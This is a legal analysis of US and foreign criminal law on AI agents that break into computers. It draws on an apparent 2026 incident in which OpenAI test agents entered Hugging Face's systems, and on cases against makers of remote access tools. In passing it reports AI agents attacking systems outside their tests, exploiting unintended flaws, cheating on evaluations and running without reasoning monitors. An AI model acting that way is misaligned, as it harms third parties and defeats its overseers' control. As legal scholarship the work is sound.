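Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, argues that there is nobody to charge, because "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone." Voss is a software developer, not a lawyer, but the statute supports this reading. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, but the offence in (a)(2) doesn't require malice, so its absence would not be a defence. It matters much more that nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

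Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, disagree. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they suggest that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off could be reckless under (a)(5)(B), even if its internet access is restricted. They cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court let a CFAA claim go ahead after a carmaker's remote software update caused damage the company had not intended. But Porsche meant to connect to its customers' cars, whereas OpenAI did not mean to connect to Hugging Face. Under (a)(5)(B), recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must still be intentional.

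Alston & Bird expect courts to ask whether the break-in was a foreseeable result of what the user told the agent to do. OpenAI did have some warning. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the evaluation group METR had already found models routinely cheating on its hardest tasks. Voss adds that the ExploitGym paper, which OpenAI staff co-wrote, appeared in May and reported that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them through a flaw other than the assigned one. But exploiting a different flaw in the assigned program is very different from attacking another company. Foreseeability is also a test for negligence, and foreseeing a result is not the same as intending it, though a jury can treat an obvious risk as evidence of intent.

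Criminal law sometimes treats a person as intending a result she knew was practically certain. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, so the result was far from certain in any single run. The British AI Security Institute saw unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12, though not all of them were break-ins. A developer that knew of such a rate and ran the test another thousand times could be practically certain that some agent would act against a stranger. Even so, I do not expect courts to call that intent.

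A railway company knows that its trains will eventually kill someone at a level crossing, but nobody says it intends the deaths.

### What the user ordered

The simplest proof of intent is the user's instruction. If a user tells an agent to break into a computer, Alston & Bird expect courts to treat the agent as the instrument of the crime and attribute the intent to the user. It should not matter that the agent chose the method, just as it doesn't matter whether a burglar who hires a locksmith knows how the lock works.

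An instruction can also show conditional intent. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court upheld a carjacking conviction because the defendant was prepared to kill or seriously injure the driver if necessary, although he never had to. By the same reasoning, a user who writes "get me the file, and break in if you have to" intends a break-in. Voss imagines a bot that robs a bank after its owner tells it to make as much money as possible, and feels that this must be a crime. The answer depends on whether the owner had accepted robbery as a means or never thought of it.

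The order may not establish criminal intent, because it may cover something quite different from what happened. OpenAI and Anthropic told their models to hack, and Anthropic set no limits on where to look for the flag, but their staff believed that the only available targets were part of the test. Criminal law can transfer intent from one victim to another, as when a man shoots at his enemy and hits a bystander. Here there is no criminal intent to transfer, because attacking a test machine with its owner's permission is lawful.

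### Wilful blindness

A person who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it can be as guilty as one who knows it. In the leading case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant both to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court rejected a looser test that required only deliberate indifference to a known risk.

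Alston & Bird think the doctrine could apply to a business that runs highly capable agents and deliberately avoids finding out how they get results. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) go further and suggest that failing to stress-test an agent in a high-risk setting may support an inference that its operator was aware of the danger. Their suggestion is hard to reconcile with *Global-Tech*. A company that never tests its agent may be negligent or even reckless, but it hasn't necessarily taken a deliberate step to stay ignorant. General awareness that agents misbehave also falls short of a belief that this agent is probably breaking into something.

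The doctrine also substitutes for knowledge, but (a)(2) requires intent. If courts accept knowledge on the question of permission, the doctrine may be enough to show that a user knew her agent had none. It is less clear whether the doctrine can show that she meant the agent to enter the system.

If OpenAI had switched off its reasoning monitors because staff feared what the monitors would find, a prosecutor would have a serious argument for criminal intent. OpenAI says it had not extended the monitors to these tests, which suggests an oversight. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks they considered before reducing any safeguard. This is sensible, but the record could later prove that the company knew of the risk.

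### Acting through an innocent agent

Someone who gets a child or a deceived courier to carry out a crime is as guilty as if he had done it himself. The person who physically acts is called an innocent agent because he lacks the guilty mind. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) see this doctrine as one way to trace an AI system's conduct back to the people responsible for it. An AI agent fits the role quite well because it can perform every act the crime requires but cannot itself be guilty.

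A court might object that the innocent-agent doctrine was made for human go-betweens, but this hardly matters in practice, because if the AI agent is only a tool, its user has committed the crime directly. The more serious problem, as Voss notes, is that the person behind the innocent agent must have the criminal intent himself. A man who orders his dog to attack a neighbour is guilty of the attack, but he has given no such order if the dog slips its lead.

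In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers a user who sets a lawful goal for an agent that then commits a crime. Krook finds a "responsibility gap", in which harm occurs and nobody is held responsible. Krook proposes closing this gap with new laws, including strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge and an offence of knowingly bypassing an agent's guardrails. Strict liability would be severe for a user who only requested a lawful task, such as making a spreadsheet. These proposals would also need legislation, because courts can't find intent under existing doctrine when nobody had it.

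### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. He wanted to show how weak security was, and designed the program to use little of each computer's capacity. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and in 1991 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove that Morris intended the unauthorized access, but not that he intended the damage. Congress has since rewritten the provision, but (a)(5)(C) keeps that distinction.

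Cohen and colleagues rely on *Morris* because Morris's program spread without further direction from him. The case rules out two excuses that the user of an agent might offer. Morris was guilty even though he had not chosen each computer that his program entered and had not wanted any of them to crash. A user who tells an agent to break into as many companies as it can find is in much the same position.

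But Morris wrote his program to enter computers he had no right to use, and was surprised by how quickly it did so. OpenAI and Anthropic did not expect their agents to enter strangers' computers at all. *Morris* would be a much better precedent against a developer that released an agent expecting it to break into outside systems but hoping it would do no harm.

### Treating the agent's goal as its principal's

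Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has always been more than a description of someone's mental state, because courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. On this view, a court could attribute an agent's conduct to the people behind it without deciding whether the agent intends anything.

In an experiment offered in support of the argument, an agent had to build a working web server while the test environment kept introducing faults, such as missing components and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal, and it almost never just repeated a command that had failed. When a person keeps changing methods in pursuit of the same end, courts treat that as evidence of purpose. The experiment shows that an agent can behave this way, but not that the user shared whatever purpose the agent formed along the way.

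The comparison with corporations has the same weakness. A company is normally guilty because an employee with a guilty mind acted on its behalf. Some courts have also combined what several employees knew, which might let a prosecutor add the May warnings at OpenAI to what other staff knew in July. But combined knowledge doesn't amount to an intention to enter Hugging Face's computers. Voss also reports that law professor Gabriel Weil thinks the rule making employers liable for their staff doesn't apply, because a model is not an employee.

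It is also unclear to whom a court would attribute the agent's goal as intent. Krook observes that an AI agent has a developer as well as a user, and that the developer shapes what it will do. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for such hidden principals and needs adapting. If none of these people had a guilty mind, a criminal court can't solve the problem by dividing responsibility among them, as a civil court can by dividing damages.

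Gervais and Nay accept much of this. They reject machine guilt, and in criminal cases they would look at the human decision to deploy a risky system. They suggest new endangerment offences, which would punish people for knowingly creating an unjustifiable risk even if no harm followed, and they want criminal law to remain a backstop. These offences are the most promising reply to the claim that nobody can hack by negligence, but they would be new crimes, and proposing them doesn't show that the CFAA already contains such an offence.

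### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. Section 4 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), as the order is titled, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. It names the CFAA and the federal laws on identity fraud and wire fraud, and expressly includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone later uses for an unlawful purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the directive as an ongoing task with no due date.

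The executive order creates no offence, and a president could not use one to change the CFAA's mental elements. Cohen and colleagues say that companies may now face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. Prosecution may well have become more likely, but the same conduct is criminal as before. The order's wording also fits people who set out to use AI for a break-in much better than companies that lose control of a test.

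### Intent in the three cases

The furniture shop owner in case one plainly has the intent that (a)(2) requires. He faces the five-year maximum because he wanted the customer list for his business. A fraud charge under (a)(4) is less certain, because exploiting an unpatched flaw doesn't obviously deceive anyone. The rival can also sue him under section 1030(g) if its qualifying losses, including the cost of its investigation, reach $5,000. The operator and the developer did not know of his request, so neither intended to commit the offence.

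The purchasing manager in case two is probably not guilty, because she wanted prices and never considered that the agent might use a stolen password. A prosecutor would ask whether she knew the prices were behind a login and, if so, how she expected the agent to get them without an account. She might have expected it to find a published price list or ask the supplier for an account. Wilful blindness would require evidence that she thought a break-in likely and avoided finding out, for example by ignoring a warning and telling the agent to stop showing its steps. If she learned about the password and sent the agent back for next month's prices, she would have the intent the second time. The operator's failure to set a rule about other people's logins looks careless, but carelessness is not enough for the CFAA.

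In case three, the developer's engineers intended an attack on their own simulated network. They knew it was connected to the internet, which makes their conduct look worse than that of Anthropic's staff, who thought there was no connection. Voss reports an argument often made in OpenAI's defence, that removing the brakes for a crash test doesn't make the crash a crime. But a crash test takes place on a closed track, and these engineers had left an internet connection open. Leaving it open may well be reckless, but without an intention to enter the software firm's server, it is not an offence under (a)(2) or any part of (a)(5) that depends on access. Section 1030(g) allows a civil suit only where there has been a violation, so the firm would have to look to other civil law.

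Prosecutors could consider other crimes if someone were hurt. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company, although it had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Case three has no equivalent of the driver, because nobody was watching the run. If an engineer had seen the agent inside the firm's server and let it finish, the developer's position would be far worse, because a person would then have chosen to continue the access.

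## Helping a crime by supplying the tool: the remote access cases

A company can be guilty of a break-in without entering anyone's computer if it deliberately helps the person who does. Unlike some other laws, the CFAA doesn't ban hacking tools themselves, so for someone who only makes and sells a tool, the main criminal risk under the CFAA is being charged with helping a break-in. In the 2010s US prosecutors won convictions against the makers of several programs used to control or attack other people's computers. The evidence in those cases is a good guide to what a prosecutor would look for in a case against the supplier of a hacking agent.

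### Helping, agreeing and merely selling

To aid and abet a federal crime, a person must do something that furthers it and intend to help it happen. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Justice Kagan (2025) quotes an older formula, under which the helper takes part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Somebody must also have committed the crime. In cases two and three, probably nobody had the intent that the CFAA requires, so there would be no crime for a supplier to have aided.

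A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, which each member joins knowingly and intending it to succeed. The members don't all have to know each other, and they can be guilty even if the crime never takes place. An ordinary sale is not a conspiracy, because the buyer and seller agree only on the goods and the price.

Both offences depend on the difference between knowing that a crime will happen and intending to help it. A shop that sells thousands of crowbars can be sure that a few will go to burglars, but it isn't trying to help them. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that had done much more than make ordinary sales. The average physician needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year, but the pharmacy was selling one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. It gave him discounts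 on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, even after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. Morphine has obvious lawful uses, so a product's lawful uses are not a complete defence for its seller.

*United States v. Zambrano* (1985) is at the other extreme. A man sold plain plastic cards that middlemen turned into counterfeit credit cards. The cards were legal, but the appeals court reasoned that nobody would have bought them except to commit fraud, and inferred that he intended the fraud.

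Most dual-use tools fall between the morphine and the cards. They have lawful buyers, and the seller usually knows much less about each buyer than the pharmacy knew about the doctor. Prosecutors therefore rely heavily on how the maker sold the tool.

### Blackshades and LuminosityLink

Alex Yücel co-created a RAT called Blackshades and sold it from 2010, typically for $40. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Swedish Co-Creator Of “Blackshades” Malware* reports that several thousand people in more than 100 countries bought it and used it to infect more than half a million computers.

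The evidence of intent was strong. Yücel's organisation advertised on hacker forums and paid employees to promote the program and support its customers. Buyers could secretly record a victim's keystrokes, steal passwords and watch through the webcam. The program also had "spreaders", which sent malicious links from a victim's social media account so that friends would click on them. A help desk may need to install software silently, but it has no use for spreaders.

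Yücel pleaded guilty and received 57 months in prison, a much longer sentence than two of his customers received. One who spied on victims through their webcams got a year and a day, and another who stole financial information from more than 400 people got two years. But Yücel may have done more than supply the tool. Prosecutors alleged that his server held thousands of stolen usernames and passwords, and that he had told a business partner about credit card numbers he had stolen. His case is therefore a poor guide to how courts would treat a maker who hacks nobody.

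Yücel's case produced a useful ruling. He argued that section 1030(a)(5)(A), the intentional damage offence, was unconstitutionally vague as applied to him. A criminal law is too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to punish whom they like. Yücel pointed out that remote access tools are legal and that administrators everywhere use them.

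In *United States v. Yucel*, Judge Castel (2015) rejected the challenge. He held that installing the program without the owner's permission causes the damage, because the computer then no longer responds only to its owner's commands. A remote access tool that the owner has authorized does not cause this damage. He added that requiring intentional damage helps keep innocent conduct outside the statute.

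On this reading, an intruder can commit the damage offence without deleting anything. If the agent in case one installed a hidden program to keep control of the rival's server, and its user intended that damage, the user could be charged under (a)(5)(A) as well as for taking the customer list. Castel, a trial judge, distinguished earlier cases in which departing employees had copied files but installed nothing.

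Colton Grubbs, a 21-year-old from Kentucky, pleaded guilty in 2018 over a similar program, LuminosityLink. According to Krebs on Security, a news site on computer crime, security experts said thousands of customers had used it to enter tens of thousands of computers in 78 countries. Grubbs stressed in his marketing that the program could install itself without notice and stop antivirus software from removing it. He admitted knowing that some customers would use it without their victims' permission, and a judge sentenced him to 30 months. That knowledge alone would not have been enough, but his marketing made it fairly easy to infer that he wanted those customers.

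### NanoCore and the case for the defence

Taylor Huddleston's prosecution alarmed programmers more because nobody accused him of hacking anyone. He wrote NanoCore, a $25 RAT that could log keystrokes, download stored passwords and turn on the webcam. In *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One*, which The Daily Beast published before his plea, he says he hoped to sell it to school administrators, support firms and worried parents. He announced it in January 2013 on HackForums, a large site with sections on ordinary programming and on breaking into computers.

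Huddleston said he had a zero tolerance policy towards crime. He told customers NanoCore was not malware, and he remotely disabled the copies of buyers he caught hacking. When tutorials on infecting victims appeared on YouTube, he changed the control panel to show the user's licence number, so he could identify and revoke the copy in the video. He eventually removed the password and keystroke functions. Some customers were furious, and one compared him to a man who sells guns in a war zone and insists they are only for target shooting.

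Prosecutors also relied on HackForums, naming it eight times in the indictment. But their best evidence concerned Huddleston's other product, Net Seal, which let software sellers issue licences and block unpaid copies. Zachary Shames, a college student, used it to sell Limitless, a program that secretly recorded keystrokes. Krebs on Security (2017) quotes the indictment as alleging that Shames made at least 1,000 payments to Huddleston, and that more than 3,000 people used Limitless to enter over 16,000 computers.

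Net Seal also weakens Huddleston's account of the bans. Allison Nixon of the security firm Flashpoint told Krebs that PayPal kept suspending HackForums sellers for links to crime, so the sellers valued anyone who could get payments through. Net Seal's lock let Huddleston cut off hackers, but it also stopped customers from pirating the software or reversing their payments. He may have meant every warning he posted, but he would have had a business reason to use the system even if he hadn't.

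Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2017) reports that he admitted intending his products "to be used maliciously". He was sentenced to 33 months in prison in February 2018.

The Justice Department announced the sentence in two releases that give different figures for how many computers NanoCore users targeted. *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018), from the prosecutors in Virginia, puts the number at over 100,000. *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018), from the department's national press office, puts it at "tens of thousands". Both figures include failed attempts, so neither shows how many computers were infected.

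Critics worried about what the case meant for all makers of dual-use software. Huddleston's lawyer compared him to the manufacturer of a handgun used in a robbery. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Daily Beast that criminal liability in such cases usually requires clear intent to promote the criminal use, but that the uncertainty alone could deter developers. He also suspected that prosecutors, unable to find the anonymous users, were going after people they could find. Huddleston complained that hackers also abuse commercial products such as TeamViewer, yet the FBI does not raid their makers.

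Mark Rumold, a lawyer at EFF, was less worried. He didn't read the charges as making it illegal to sell a RAT, though he conceded that no precise set of facts separates a lawful sale from a conspiracy. The record supports his reading of the charges, because in each of these prosecutions the government had more evidence than a program's popularity with criminals. The lack of a clear line is still a serious problem for a programmer who can't afford a trial. Huddleston had a respectable argument about NanoCore, at least before his admission, but because he pleaded guilty, no jury or appeals court ever assessed it.

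### Scan4You goes to trial

Ruslans Bondars did go to trial. From at least 2009 until 2016, he ran Scan4You, a service that told customers whether antivirus programs would detect a file. Unlike other scanning services, Scan4You did not report its results to antivirus companies, so a hacker could keep adjusting malware until no program detected it. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that one customer tested malware there that was later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers.

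In 2018 a jury convicted Bondars of two conspiracies and of aiding and abetting computer intrusions, but acquitted him of aiding and abetting wire fraud. The court sentenced him to 168 months in prison. On appeal he argued that he had built a legitimate service, never communicated directly with its users and knew nothing of any user's criminal plans.

Judge Diaz (2020) upheld the convictions in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, writing for a unanimous panel of the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states. Bondars and his partner, Jurijs Martisevs, had advertised Scan4You on hacker forums, promoted other malware on their own site and made agreements with prolific hackers. They used aliases and developed their own malware with the service. Their messages were especially damaging. When Martisevs told Bondars that the US authorities were investigating Scan4You, Bondars replied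 that they needed to be discreet. After a partner's arrest, they discussed scaling back and "clean[ing] up the news", then carried on as usual.

Bondars also objected that the verdict form let the jury convict him for helping "a" computer intrusion instead of a particular one. The panel answered that the jury had to find he knew of a relevant crime and intended to further that same crime. He did not have to know the identity of everyone involved, which matters for any mass-market tool because its maker will rarely know users by name.

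The panel relied on *Zambrano*, the plastic cards case, to infer Bondars's intent from what he knew. The comparison isn't perfect, because penetration testers may also want to keep a payload from antivirus companies. Anonymity alone would therefore have been weak evidence, but the advertising and the messages were stronger evidence of intent. Bondars was convicted at trial and lost his appeal, but the appeal opinion is unpublished, so it is not binding precedent even in the court that issued it.

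### The Supreme Court's limits

Three recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder to hold a supplier liable for its customers' wrongs. All three were civil suits.

*Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose after a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ordered the suit dismissed. It held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrong, whereas the companies had treated ISIS like any other user. The plaintiffs had identified no duty to cut off customers who used the services for illegal ends. The Court did accept that very substantial help may require less proof of knowledge, and the reverse.

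In *Smith & Wesson* (2025), Mexico accused American gun manufacturers of helping dealers who sold to traffickers. Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, accepted that such sales happen and that the manufacturers know it. But Mexico had not named the dealers or linked the manufacturers to any particular sale, and Mexico itself alleged that the manufacturers sold to honest and dishonest dealers on equal terms. A supplier can be liable for helping a whole category of crimes only if its participation is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to monitor dealers is an omission, which will rarely be enough. It also didn't matter that some guns' designs appealed to the cartels, since many lawful buyers liked them too.

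*Cox v. Sony*, decided on March 25, 2026, concerned an internet provider whose subscribers shared music illegally. Record companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 infringement notices. Over two years, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Cox was not liable, and seven justices said a provider intends its users' infringement only if it induces the infringement or offers a service tailored to infringement.

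*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) argues that the majority ignored the difference between products and services. The maker of a video recorder has no further dealings with the buyer, while an internet provider has a continuing relationship with each customer and may learn what that customer is doing. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting available. She would still have ruled for Cox, because Cox could not tell from a notice about a household's connection which person had infringed or would do so again.

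### How far the limits reach into criminal law

The reasoning in *Smith & Wesson* applies almost completely to criminal cases. A federal statute shields gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) explains that Mexico could not overcome that protection by proving negligence alone. It had to show that the manufacturers had aided and abetted gun crimes, so the Court applied the same criminal statute that prosecutors used against Bondars. *Taamneh* interpreted a civil terrorism law but drew heavily on criminal cases. The Court calls the criminal and civil doctrines roughly similar but not identical, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Rieders Travis.

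*Cox* has much less force outside copyright. The majority took its two grounds for liability from the Court's copyright precedents and from patent law, and the decision does not limit federal criminal law to them. A criminal court could still convict a supplier on the facts of *Direct Sales*, where one customer's orders and the seller's response to them showed that they shared a purpose.

The civil cases also failed partly because the plaintiffs lacked evidence that prosecutors can often get, since the FBI can seize computers and read messages. Mexico, for example, could not show what the manufacturers knew about particular dealers. Yücel and Bondars would probably be convicted today, since both promoted their products to criminals. Huddleston's sales of NanoCore, taken alone, would be a closer case, because he sold it to everyone on the same terms and cut off some abusers. His help to Shames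 was directed at a known seller of malware and looks much more like *Direct Sales*.

Prosecutors also have their own policy on toolmakers. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, cites an August 2025 speech by Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division. He said developers who make neutral tools without criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. He was speaking about digital assets, and a later administration could take a different view.

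### Three kinds of AI product

A Just Security guide compares two prosecutions to show how courts and juries infer purpose. Staff at Backpage, a site full of prostitution ads, rewrote the ads to disguise them and coached customers on getting past its moderators. Several Backpage executives were convicted. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, but it handled those parcels like any others, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. The guide looks at how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals and whether the company built its business around them.

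The table applies these questions, and the evidence from the RAT cases, to three typical AI products.

| Evidence | General-purpose model | Model sold on criminal forums as having no limits | Agent sold for security testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is sold | To the public | Where criminals shop | To security teams, or to anyone who downloads it |
| How it is advertised | For lawful work of many kinds | For its willingness to help with crime | For authorized tests |
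| Features that hide an attack | None built for the purpose | Often a selling point | Present, with a lawful use |
| Help for buyers | The same for everyone | Advice on attacking victims | Advice on attacking systems the buyer may test |
| Inference about intent | Weak | Strong | Depends on dealings with particular buyers |

In case one, the general-purpose model writes an exploit for the rival's particular server. That is far more detailed help than Backpage's staff gave anyone, and Twitter merely carried ISIS's posts. A prosecutor would therefore have less trouble showing that the developer did something to further the crime. But the editing at Backpage was good evidence of intent because people did it and understood why. Nobody at the developer reads the furniture shop owner's request, so the detail of the model's answer is not evidence of what the developer wanted. Neither the developer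 nor the operator is an accessory on these facts. The operator's position would change if an employee read the request and told the owner how to reword it to avoid a refusal.

Security researchers also need models that will write exploits, so a model's lack of refusals doesn't prove criminal intent either. The seller of the "no limits" model risks liability because he offers it to criminals as a way to commit crimes, much as Yücel offered Blackshades. He may only be reselling access to someone else's model, in which case the original developer is in roughly the position of the gun manufacturers, who sold through distributors and were not shown to know about the rogue dealers further down the chain.

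The security-testing agent is the hardest to judge. Its ability to evade detection has a lawful purpose, as it does in commercial exploit frameworks, so its features prove little about its creator's intent. ARTEX's creator said his framework was for authorized testing and published it openly on GitHub, a far more suitable place than HackForums to release a legitimate tool. Criminals adopted it within weeks, but that doesn't prove he wanted them to. A prosecutor would want to see his messages. If a user had written that he was stuck inside a bank's network without permission, and the creator had helped him get further, the label "for authorized testing" would be a very weak defense.

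### What abuse reports prove

AI developers regularly publish accounts of how criminals have misused their models and which users they have banned. These reports show that the developer knows some customers are hackers, and a prosecutor might quote them to a jury. But under *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, such general knowledge isn't enough to make a supplier liable for aiding a crime, even when the supplier could do more to prevent the misuse.

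The reports are also evidence of good faith, because a company that wants criminal customers has little reason to find them, ban them and publish how it did so. Bondars and Martisevs, by contrast, discussed how to hide bad publicity. In *Cox*, the majority counted the company's warnings and terminations in its favour, although it had terminated only 32 accounts. A company should still not rely too much on bans, since those Huddleston imposed did not outweigh his work for a malware seller.

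A developer takes a greater risk when it identifies a particular criminal and keeps serving him. Cox could not tell who in a household was downloading music, but a developer that hosts its model can often read the instructions and see the attack in progress. Suppose its staff report that a customer is using the model to break into a hospital's computers, and a manager leaves the account open because the customer spends $200,000 a month. The report would then prove that the developer knew of a specific crime.

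The developer would answer that it had merely failed to cut off a customer, which *Taamneh* treats as an omission, and it could point to FedEx. The prosecutor would reply that the model was still writing the intruder's commands, and that under *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) a person who actively participates in a crime while knowing its extent and character intends that crime. The prosecutor probably has the better argument, at least for commands the model wrote after the manager's decision. Closing the account promptly would avoid the problem. Deliberately not looking would be risky, because a jury can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

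## Laws that ban hacking tools as such

Aiding a break-in is a crime only if somebody breaks in or tries to. Many countries also have tool offences, which apply earlier, when a person makes, sells or obtains a program for hacking. These allow the police to arrest the seller of an attack agent before it has any victims. Legislators find it hard to write a tool offence that covers the seller but not penetration testers, because the testers may use the same program he sells.

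### The treaties

Most of these laws are modelled on article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime that the United States, Britain and Germany have all joined. It requires each member to punish anyone who produces, sells, distributes or otherwise makes available a device, including a computer program, "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or systems. The person must act without right and intend someone to use the device for one of those crimes. Possessing the device with the same intent is also an offence. The same rules cover passwords and access codes, except that these need not be designed for crime.

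The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* says that hackers' demand for tools can create a black market, so the drafters wanted to stop the trade at its source, as an earlier treaty had tried to do with counterfeiting. They considered covering only devices designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could rarely prove this. They also rejected covering every device, because then only the supplier's intent would have made a sale criminal. They compromised on devices designed "primarily" for crime, which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools. They also required direct intent, which means that the supplier must want someone to commit the crime, not merely foresee that a few customers will.

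Article 6 also exempts tools made or supplied for purposes such as authorized testing. A tester with permission lacks the required intent anyway, so the exemption mostly removes doubt. Members can opt out of much of the article but must at least ban trafficking in passwords. The United States opted out for tools that damage data or disrupt systems.

Article 7 of EU Directive 2013/40 repeats the "designed or adapted primarily" test and the requirement of intent. Unlike the Budapest Convention, it does not require a ban on possession, and it lets countries ignore minor cases. Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in the text published by the Council of the EU, follows Budapest almost word for word, including the exclusion for authorized testing. The UN treaty is not yet in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries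 have signed it but it has only three of the 40 required ratifications. The United States has not signed.

### Britain: intending misuse or believing it likely

Parliament added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in 2006. The section applies to any "article", including any program or data in electronic form, regardless of what it was designed to do. It creates three offences, each with a maximum sentence of two years. The first is making, adapting, supplying or offering an article, intending it to be used in a computer crime. The second is supplying or offering an article "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. The third is obtaining an article in order to commit such a crime or to supply it for one.

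Suppose a man sells a password cracker to a customer who has been complaining about his ex-wife. If the seller hopes the customer will use it to get into her email, he commits the first offence. If he does not hope for this but believes the customer will probably do it, he commits the second. The treaties require countries to criminalise only the first.

Security companies worried about the second offence from the start because researchers use many of the same tools as criminals. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reports that the government published guidelines after these companies lobbied it. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, the current guidance for prosecutors, says that merely suspecting misuse does not count as belief. It tells prosecutors to consider what the article does and whether the supplier thought about who would use it,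 for example by sending it only to a vetted list of security professionals. They should also consider whether the article is sold through legitimate channels, is widely installed and is widely used for lawful purposes, and whether someone developed it "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing an offence. That last phrase confuses two tests, since a program's primary purpose need not be its only one.

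Neither the statute nor the guidance explains how to apply "likely" to a product with thousands of users. A seller of 10,000 copies of a scanner may be certain that 50 will go to criminals, though any particular copy will almost certainly go to someone honest. He therefore believes that misuse is likely if the "article" is the scanner in general, as does the maker of every popular security tool, but not if it is the individual copy. Treating each copy as the "article" is more sensible and fits better with the guidance, which counts widespread lawful use in the supplier's favour.

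### Germany: the programmer's purpose

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, in force since August 2007, punishes anyone who prepares data espionage or interception by making, obtaining or distributing a computer program whose purpose is to commit such an offence. The maximum sentence was one year and is now two. Before Parliament passed Section 202c, Stuckenberg's *Stellungnahme* warned legislators that harmless everyday programs can also help a hacker, so a program's suitability for crime must not be enough for liability.

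Three people asked the Federal Constitutional Court to strike the offence down. One managed penetration tests for a security firm. Another was a professor who gave his students scanners such as nmap, which lists the machines and services on a network. He had heard that some students misused the tools. The third had nmap on his own Linux computer.

In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the BVerfG turned all three complainants away because the offence did not apply to what they described. It held that being suitable for crime, even especially suitable, does not make crime a program's purpose. Someone must have developed or modified the program with the intention of committing computer crimes, and that intention must be outwardly visible. It might show in the program's construction, or in sales and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Dual-use tools such as nmap therefore fall outside section 202c.

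The manager's case was harder because his firm also collected malware from dubious internet forums, and that malware probably was written for crime. But he used it only on systems whose owners had agreed to a test, so he was not preparing an offence. The BVerfG assumed, with nearly all German scholars, that conditional intent is enough, so the supplier need only expect a crime and accept it, not want it. This standard is broader than the Budapest Convention's, which requires direct intent. German suppliers' main protection is the narrow definition of a prohibited program.

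Because the court declined to take up the complaints, its reading does not formally bind criminal courts. But they would be unwise to ignore it, because the court also held that treating a tool's suitability for crime as its purpose would violate the constitutional rule that a crime must be defined by statute.

### The United States: interception devices

No federal statute bans hacking tools in general. The CFAA bans trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, and two other statutes apply to particular kinds of tool.

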